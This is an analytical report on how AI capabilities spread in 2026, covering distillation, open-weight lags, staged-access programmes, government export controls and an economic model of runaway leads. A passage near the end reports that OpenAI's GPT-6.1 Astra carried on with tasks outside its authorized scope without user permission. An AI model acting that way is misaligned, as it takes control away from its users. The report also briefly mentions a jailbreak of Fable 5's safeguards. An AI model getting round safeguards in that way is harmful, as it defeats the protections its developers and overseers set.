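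Ho doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-weight developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho's reason is that the leaders copy ideas too, especially from developers who publish theirs. A follower also has to run its own training after it understands an idea, and if that takes three months, the leader can use that time to make further progress.

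Distillation helps followers more. Ho roughly estimates that it could narrow a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several but probably not close it. Its success depends on the size of the model being trained. On a hard mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, a version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

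Developers have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own claims, and it uses them to argue for controls on chip exports. If they are accurate, a follower can begin copying a model almost as soon as it goes on sale, even if the terms of service prohibit it.

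### Letting the leader pay for the early steps

A fast follower could go further and use the leader's AI as a researcher. Suppose a leader trains three generations of AI, each of which does much of the work of designing the next, and then sells access to the third. A rival buys access and uses it to develop a fourth. If each generation cost $10 billion to develop, the leader has spent $30 billion, while the rival has spent only what the leader charges for access. Both would have to spend the same amount to develop the fourth generation. An intelligence explosion would then work against whoever started it, because rivals would need to pay for only the last step.

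This argument is persuasive about cost but weaker about who reaches generation four first. The leader's staff can start work on the fourth generation as soon as the third is usable, weeks or months before the third goes on sale. To overtake the leader, the rival then has to work faster, which it probably can't do if it has a tenth of the computing power.

The argument fails if the leader doesn't sell the third generation. It could keep the model for its own research and sell a weaker general model, strong models for narrow tasks, or products its AI has made. It could also sell the full model but limit how much each customer can use, which would be enough to keep customers from doing AI research with it if that research takes many copies running at once. All of these options cost the leader revenue, which it may need for its next training run, and a competitor that sells its best model could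 take its customers. Someone might also steal the model's weights.

The leader could instead sell the model but ban customers from using it to build competing AI, though such a ban would be hard to enforce. Anthropic detects distillation by looking for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, yet it says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A rival's engineer who asks for help with training code looks much like any other programmer. A leader that wants to stop fast followers would therefore do better to withhold the model than to rely on its terms of service. Anyone who holds the diffusion view has to explain why the leader wouldn't do so.

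### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of how fast ability spreads, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI compares them with closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long an open-weight model takes to match each score a closed model has reached. For example, DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. AISI measures hacking ability. Epoch AI has also examined hacking, as well as whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture.

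| Source and period | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
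| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

All the figures for the lag fall between a few months and most of a year, with no clear trend. The lag has grown slightly on Epoch AI's general index, and it has been growing since January 2025 in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, but AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking.

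Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is generous to open-weight models. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted the open-weight model as matching the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required its estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

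The difference between results on public and private questions also suggests that the shorter figures are too low. Developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a published test, and open-weight developers seem to do this more. But some of the difference may come from how the models are hosted. To keep private questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

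The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In AISI's tests, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its figures are not a forecast of how soon open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

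An early test of that came in July, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. They gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

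The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. An adviser to the US government had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Fable's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its outputs would learn little about hacking. AISI and CAISI switched off such safeguards when they tested the American models. If The Decoder is right, an ability that a developer withholds spreads more slowly than one it sells, as the weakness in the fast-follower argument implies. But the hardest skills might take the longest to reproduce whether or not there are outputs to copy.

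Withholding models did not contain hacking ability for long. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

All of these lags start on the day a closed model reaches customers, or at least testers. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before ordinary customers could buy a model of the same class. An open-weight user who was four months behind those customers would be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's staff.

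### When a constant lag becomes a growing gap

There is strong evidence that ability spreads, but leads can still last because the leaders keep improving too. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training: more people can afford to reach any given level (the access effect), and everyone can reach a higher level for the same money (the performance effect). Whoever spends the most therefore still reaches each new level first. Smaller developers get there later and individuals later still, and by then the biggest spenders have reached a higher level.

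A simple formula gives the delay. Let $R$ be the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and let $f$ be the factor by which the cost of a given ability falls each year. If budgets stay fixed and both sides get every improvement in efficiency at the same time, the follower reaches the leader's level after

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln f}$$

years. The cost of the image classifier fell 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is always about 21 months behind. Now suppose that progress becomes ten times faster, so that costs fall by as much in five weeks as they used to in a year. The lag shrinks to about two months. The gap in ability stays the same, because the leader still has ten times the budget.

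Faster progress doesn't widen the gap if followers speed up as much as the leader. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons followers might speed up less. Large developers have increased their spending faster than others, and they can keep some of their improvements in hardware and algorithms to themselves. Followers also face delays that may not shrink when research gets faster. They have to wait for the leader to release a model before they can copy it, and they need time to install chips and complete a training run.

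If delays like these keep the lag constant, the gap in ability grows in proportion to the speed of progress. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and six months behind by the stricter test. Closed models therefore gained about 16 points a year. For comparison, GPT-5.5 of April 2026 scores about 32 points higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

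| Speed of progress | Gap if the lag stays at six months | Lag that would keep the gap at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 8 points | 6 months |
| Twice today's | 16 points | 3 months |
| Ten times today's | 80 points | 18 days |

If AI progress ran at ten times today's speed, a follower still six months behind would face a gap two and a half times as wide as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. To stay as close as it is now, it would have to copy each advance within 18 days, but Ho allows three months for a training run alone.

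A short lag can hide a large gap even without a general acceleration. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another broad index, about level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. Measuring the lag from the last closed model that an open model has matched leaves out how long it will take to match the newest one.

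A lead matters less on tasks with a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and extra computing power has added very little since. Once leaders reach a ceiling, followers catch up. Much office work may be approaching one, which would explain why so many companies choose cheaper models. A programmer who commented on *How far behind are open models* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers a small open-weight model, because having to supervise it closely makes it easier to keep understanding the code.

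Even then, an early leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so people might stay with it even if a competitor's model were just as good. A small advantage can also be worth a lot in litigation and, in Leicht's example, in financial trading. When a model can first do something entirely new, its developer may have a monopoly on that ability until other developers' models can do it too.

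AI research could be the most important case, because a better model can help its developer widen the gap in ability. Leading developers can run more copies of better models on their own research than followers can. Ho describes the current gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expects that to change within a few years. The gap could then grow even if the followers' share of the world's computing power stayed the same.

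## The case for narrow access first and wider access later, and its record in 2026

Developers who restrict a new model usually say that defenders need time to repair software before attackers get the same tools, and they promise to widen access once they have safeguards that work. If they keep that promise, early users get a head start but not a lasting advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran programmes of this kind in 2026, so the promise can now be compared with their record.

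### Why defenders might go first

Before launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The model also found one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers fixed both, so an attacker who later gets the same model won't find those two flaws on an up-to-date machine. If everyone had received the model on the same day, the maintainers would have had to find and fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

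A short head start can therefore do lasting good if defenders use it before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, withholding the model from everyone would have wasted the time available. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* makes a similar case for the company's Fairwind programme. It says defenders gain their edge by shortening the time between detecting a flaw and patching it.

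Anthropic hopes the result will be "a permanent advantage for defenders". This would differ from lock-in because the partners' competitors also benefit from fixes to shared software.

By June, Anthropic considered verification, disclosure and patching to be the bottleneck, because models of this class find flaws faster than people can deal with them. This supports narrow access up to a point, since having thousands more organizations search for flaws would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed ones. But it also means that a two-month head start helps only as much as people can fix in that time. Anthropic's own terms may have slowed this work at first. On May 18, six weeks after the launch, it changed its position and let partners share threat information with others who might have similar vulnerabilities (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with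 others*).

The repairs may also never be finished. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Help Net Security quotes him saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures. If every stronger model exposes flaws that the previous one missed, defenders have a reason to get access first to each new model.

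The argument also doesn't extend easily to biology, where Fable 5.2 blocks most research tasks. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but nobody can fix human vulnerability to a new pathogen that quickly. Restrictions on biology therefore have to be justified by the danger of misuse alone, and there is no repair period after which developers could lift them.

The other half of the promise was to widen access once safeguards were ready. Anthropic said on June 2 that it still had not built strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had, and it released Fable 5 a week later.

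Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations also helped it attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. But neither the April announcement nor the June one gave a measurable standard for readiness, so outsiders could not have predicted the release date. They would also have had no agreed basis for calling the release late if Anthropic had waited another six months.

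### Objections to the people in charge

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that centralizing access can therefore seem reasonable. He objects that a handful of private companies now decide who can work with the most capable models and what research those people can do. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently make the product's answers worse when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. Researchers criticized the policy and Anthropic reversed it. Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was assuming it had the right to make that decision.

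He also thinks narrow access makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he expects the same of AI. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments and philanthropists, that would give independent scientists access to the best models and enough computing power for serious work. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

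A supporter of staged access can agree with much of this. The value of more scrutiny justifies letting independent researchers study a model, but not giving every customer its hacking functions. Learning from mistakes works best when the mistakes are small enough to recover from, and people dispute whether mistakes involving biological weapons would be. A commons with limited computing power would also need to choose its members, although the people choosing would have no models to sell.

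The outside evaluation groups METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, but like the AI Security Institute, they need the developer's consent, a weaker arrangement than Konwinski wants. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, observed that when Google first announced Gemini 4 Argon, the company had published the model's results itself, and there was little independent verification because access was restricted. Konwinski's objection is strong against letting companies choose their own examiners, but much weaker against keeping the most dangerous functions from the general public.

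Xataka also points out that restrictions protect a developer's commercial lead. It reports that Fable 5.1, unlike Mythos 5.1, had safeguards covering AI research and development as well as hacking and biology. The need to patch software can't justify the safeguard on AI research and development. A developer might say it wants to avoid speeding up AI progress dangerously, or it might want to hold back competitors, and customers would face the same restriction either way.

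Some evidence supports the first motive. While training the 5.2 models, Anthropic deliberately limited their gains in certain skills useful for AI research, such as improving the architecture of language models. Help Net Security reports the company's claim that performance in these areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, a less restricted model. Anthropic's own researchers would also lose those gains when using the 5.2 models, but the company could still train a different model for internal use.

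Shakeel Hashim makes a different complaint in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. He agrees that private companies should not decide alone who gets a model with military or intelligence uses, but he objects to how the US government took part in the decision. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further. Officials apparently worried that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

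Hashim notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but its relationship with the administration was already poor, and refusing risked making it worse. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

One reply is that improvisation was the only option in time. Legislators had failed to act for years, and an informal request can lapse without being repealed. This one seems to have been short-lived, since Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2 after several weeks of work with the government and others. But Hashim's worry about fairness remains. If officials rely on a company's fear of offending them, a company on good terms with them may get a different answer from one that isn't. The concern about computing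 power is also hard to describe as a safety matter, because it put the government in competition with the defenders who were still waiting for access.

### The June suspension and what followed

The government soon used a formal power instead. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls.

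Accounts of the reason differ. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon reportedly gave the administration a report on a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. The White House then became concerned about China's access to the model. Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers bypassed safeguards on Fable 5 and got only some software flaws from it and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests of other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model could write the same exploit code.

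Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. But it named the models it had tested, and it says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers while depriving everyone else of a general-purpose tool for 19 days. Amazon, one of the original Glasswing partners, also lost access.

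On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and customers worldwide regained access to that model on July 1. For five days, selected American organizations could use the strongest model while ordinary customers and foreign partners could use neither. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The defenders-first argument doesn't justify sorting partners by country, because a hospital outside the United States needs secure software as much as one inside it.

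Anthropic agrees with Hashim that the government should act under clear rules. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The company says the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The directive had the legal force that the earlier request lacked, but it still gave Anthropic no threshold to meet. A law that only confirmed the government's authority would therefore address only half of Hashim's objection.

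In July the government's role grew again. CNBC reported that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which organizations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed that.

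The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June may also give government testers up to 30 days with a model before partners get it. Anthropic has since promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. If the full 30 days were followed by a partner period as long as Mythos Preview's, general customers would get a model about three months after the government.

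A July column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, discusses whether such restrictions are about security or economic nationalism. It says that past trade restrictions in the name of security were mostly protectionism, but that it may be too soon to assume the same here. China was reportedly considering export bans on its own best models, which suggests that the security worries may be real, since China would lose foreign users. According to the column, Washington's restrictions depend on the assumptions that the laboratories will comply, the technology won't leak, and nobody will replicate it. The laboratories have complied so far. The assumption about replication is the weakest, because an open-weight Chinese model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks by October.

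### What opened, and what didn't

The table gives the main releases for which the developers promised or planned wider access.

| Model | First restricted access | Who received it | General release | Days between | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, and weeks earlier for many partners | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more | Never; Fable 5, of the same class, came out on June 9 | At least 63 | The model itself |
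| Claude Fable 5 | Before launch | Early testers such as Stripe | June 9, with a suspension from June 12 to July 1 | Unknown | Hacking, biology and chemistry functions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | A small number of Glasswing partners | None by November | None to count | Use without the general version's safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon | End of September | Testers, trusted partners and government users | October 13 | About 14 | Free use |
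| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI only | Cancelled | None to count | The whole model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 for Mythos | Vetted organizations | November 9 for Fable | 0 | Advanced hacking and most biology research |

For ordinary work, the developers largely kept their promise of wider access. Customers waited at least 63 days for a Mythos-class model, but later they could use Fable 5.2 on the same day that vetted organizations got Mythos 5.2. Google moved Argon from restricted to general access in about two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that Google had said from the start that paying developers and its top subscribers would be among the first to get the model when access widened.

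Prices also fell. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price of Mythos Preview. But many businesses still don't buy the strongest model when they can. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports August figures from Ramp that put Fable at just 11% of spending on Anthropic's models. Some customers were therefore giving up an advantage that they were now allowed to buy.

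Access to the hacking functions widened much more slowly. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools for cyber defence. By then it had admitted about 200 organizations, or at most about one for every thousand in that estimate. Google's Fairwind, which began on September 2, had more than 650 partners, including government agencies, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026). The partners got Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and a repair tool called CodeMender.

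Google runs background checks on applicants to Fairwind. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organization may give access only to its internal security teams, has to track how employees use it, and can't share or resell it. These conditions make it harder for a partner to turn early access into a general business advantage, though a bank can still benefit when its security team works faster.

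Anthropic widened access in the second half of the year partly by selling the results of the model's work instead of the model. In August it put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). By November the product ran on Mythos 5.2, and any Claude Enterprise customer could use it without joining a verification programme. These customers can find and fix flaws in their own software but can't give the model arbitrary hacking tasks. The product is probably the best evidence for the defenders-first view, because it gives many more defenders what they need without giving attackers the same tools.

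Organizations that need more access can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded to three tiers on October 6 and later extended to include Mythos 5.2. The general version, Fable 5.2, also became less restrictive. In early tests it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, although it still refused to do penetration testing (simulating an attack to find weaknesses) or write code that exploits flaws. Progress wasn't steady, however, because the safeguard Anthropic added to bring back Fable 5 in July blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

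This record includes no date or test for opening the remaining functions to everyone. Xataka compares the new way of releasing models to drug trials, which go through phases, and to arms sales, which have lists of approved buyers. In 2026, Anthropic opened its models in phases for ordinary work but limited their use for hacking to an approved list that kept getting longer.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows what can happen when safeguards don't become ready. OpenAI had prepared the model for its developer conference but cancelled the release the day before. According to Xataka, the model had continued with tasks outside its authorized scope without the user's permission. OpenAI kept the model as a line of research. The cancellation may have been right, but it left OpenAI as the only possible user. OpenAI seems to still make separate versions of its released models for security work, since Anthropic's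 benchmark comparisons list a GPT-6 Cyber alongside GPT-6 Astra.

### When a fixed window never closes

Leicht's description of a typical release, in which the next model starts through the stages as the last one opens, can be turned into a calculation. The example is this reference's own. Suppose that the same group gets every new model $L$ days before everyone else, and that a new and better model arrives every $G$ days. The share of the time during which the group alone has the best model is

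$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{G}\right).$$

If a group gets each new model 60 days before everyone else, and a new model comes out every 90 days, the group alone has the best model two thirds of the time. It has the first model to itself from day 0 to day 60, then everyone has that model until day 90, when the group gets the second.

If the models instead arrive every 45 days and the window stays at 60 days, the group gets the second model on day 45, before anyone else has the first. When the public gets the first model on day 60, the group has already used the second for 15 days. The public gets the second model on day 105, when the group has had the third for 15 days. Every model eventually reaches everybody, but the group always has a better one. On average the public is $L/G$ models behind, which here is 60/45, or one and a third.

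| Length of the window | New model every 90 days | Every 45 days | Every 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% of the time | 31% | 93% |
| 30 days | 33% | 67% | Always, 2 models ahead |
| 60 days | 67% | Always, 1.3 models ahead on average | Always, 4 models ahead |

Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview between April 7 and November 9, one every 72 days on average. If it had given its partners 63 days of exclusive access each time, as it did at first, they alone would have had its best model for seven eighths of that period. In fact they had it to themselves for ordinary work only about 30% of the time, including five days in June when some American organizations had Mythos 5 back and other customers were still waiting for Fable 5. Outsiders have never received the advanced hacking functions in full.

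The government's early access of up to 30 days is the closest thing to a fixed window so far, though it is voluntary. If one developer released a model every 72 days and gave the government the full 30 days, the government would be ahead of everyone else outside that company 42% of the time. If three developers released at that pace on staggered dates, a new model would arrive every 24 days. If each model was the best available when it arrived, and all three developers gave the full 30 days, the government would always have a better model than the partners and the public.

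An advantage can be permanent without being large. A developer that releases twice as many models, each half as big an improvement, doubles $L/G$ without changing the average gap in ability. That gap depends on how much AI improves during the window. In a rapid takeoff AI would improve a great deal, so a window that seemed harmless in 2026 could create an advantage that is both permanent and large. If models arrived ten times as often as Anthropic's did, even the two weeks between Argon's announcement and its general release would leave the public about two models behind for as long as that pace lasted.

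The calculation also assumes that the window stays the same length and that the same group benefits each time. Anthropic has already shortened the window for ordinary work, but its group of partners has been more stable. When it reorganized its verification programme in October, existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier, and every tier includes new models as they come out. New applicants can join without displacing the first partners, and the announcement contains no expiry or rotation terms.

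A developer's own staff satisfy the second assumption automatically. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview 105 days before ordinary customers could buy a model of its class. If that gap held for every new model and models kept arriving every 72 days, employees would always be one or two models ahead of the public. Longer safety testing could increase that lead. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, told Hindustan Times that "pacing is not like pausing" and that the company had responded to calls for a slower pace by testing its latest models for longer.

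## Do the gains from early access grow faster than they spread?

A developer's employees may always be one or two models ahead of the public, but their lead grows only if they turn each early model into further gains faster than everyone else can copy or buy those gains. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organization RAND, models this contest between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower.

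Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. It is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't require the leader to conquer anyone or want to.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, $\Delta x$, measures how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, $\Delta z$, measures how much more work the leader's economy gets out of AI. The hardware gap, $\Delta h$, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI, including chips, data centres and electricity. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 1 means that it has 2.7 times as much. The gaps change each year according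 to three equations:

$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \psi + \mu \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The head start: how fast the leader pulls ahead in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model | 0 to 1 each |
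| $\lambda_x$ | How the technology gap affects its own growth; negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | Learning from use: how much extra deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
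| $\rho$ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| $\mu$ | How much an income lead adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

$\Delta y$ is the income gap. If hardware is plentiful and capital moves quickly to where it is most productive, the income gap equals $\Delta x + \Delta z$. If capital moves slowly, the same lead in technology and deployment takes years to have its full effect on income.

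A bloc with better AI finds more uses for it ($\rho$). Using it produces data and experience that improve the technology ($\beta$). The bloc's hardware limits how much it can use the AI, so the first equation takes the smaller of two gaps. The extra income pays for more hardware ($\mu$). Meanwhile the follower copies, adopts and builds. A $\lambda$ of −0.2 would by itself halve a gap in about three and a half years.

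Early access would enter the model through $\phi$ and $\xi$. In the simulations, these terms apply in full for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade. A $\phi$ of 0.5 would make the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's after one year. The three-month case is closest to the lead that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview, though nobody has measured $\phi$ for those months.

### How a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion

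If $\lambda_x$ is positive, a wider technology gap widens faster, and the lead runs away for any values of the other terms in the table. Sytsma treats this as the intelligence-explosion case. But a lead can also run away when all three $\lambda$ terms are negative, so that each gap would close if it were left alone. With plentiful hardware, this happens when

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, the loop in which use leads to better technology and better technology leads to more use. The right side is the combined strength of the two forces that close the gaps.

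In this example, two blocs have plentiful hardware and fast capital, and $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2. When the head start ends, the technology gap and the deployment gap are each 0.25, so the leader's income is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the follower's. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, each gap loses 20% a year to copying and regains 10% through the loop, so it shrinks at 10% a year and halves in 6.9 years. If both are 0.3, each gap grows at 10% a year and doubles in 6.9 years.

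| | $\beta = \rho = 0.1$ | $\beta = \rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta\rho$ compared with $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ | 0.01, below 0.04 | 0.09, above 0.04 |
| Income ratio at the start | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| After 6.9 years | 1.28 | 2.72 |
| After 20 years | 1.07 | 40 |

The two leaders begin with the same advantage and the follower copies equally fast in both cases, so the outcome depends entirely on how much the leader learns from using AI and how much more AI it then uses. If a bloc gets twice as much work from its AI-assisted labour force, the experience would improve its technology by about 23% a year with $\beta$ at 0.3, and by about 7% with $\beta$ at 0.1. Sytsma notes that $\beta$ and $\rho$ have no empirical precedent, which is why their ranges are wide.

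When hardware is scarce, a bloc can't deploy more AI just because its AI is better. The loop then has to go through income and chips, and a lead runs away when

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu).$$

With $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_h$ both at −0.2, the loop needs very strong learning from use unless the leader spends enormous sums on hardware:

| $\mu$ | $\beta$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
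| 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 0.003 | 13 |

Sytsma chose the range of $\mu$ to match extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. The lower figure is close to what the world spent on cloud computing in 2025, and the upper is comparable to wartime mobilization. Even with $\beta$ at the top of its range, $\mu$ in this example would have to be above 0.033, or about 3% of GDP. At present levels of spending, scarce chips therefore slow the leader down, but they could protect it if it put much more of its income into hardware than the follower could afford.

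### What 4,000 simulated contests produced

Since nobody knows most of these values, Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times and simulated each contest for 20 years, with 500 runs for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of capital.

| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold income gap, fast capital | 100-fold income gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
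| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly made the diverging runs diverge sooner, so more of them reached a hundredfold gap before the runs ended. The remaining runs were also diverging, but so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer, which few people would call dominance.

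Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive $\lambda_x$. In 80 of the others, the loop through income and hardware produced the gap. The development flywheel did so in only two, because a bloc that keeps deploying more AI soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's shorter summary of the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

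Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop a leader that had already become five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which weakens several of the feedbacks at once. The strongest version averted a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5% of the cases with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets averted the gap in only 19.3% and 0.8% of these cases, respectively. Starting early generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

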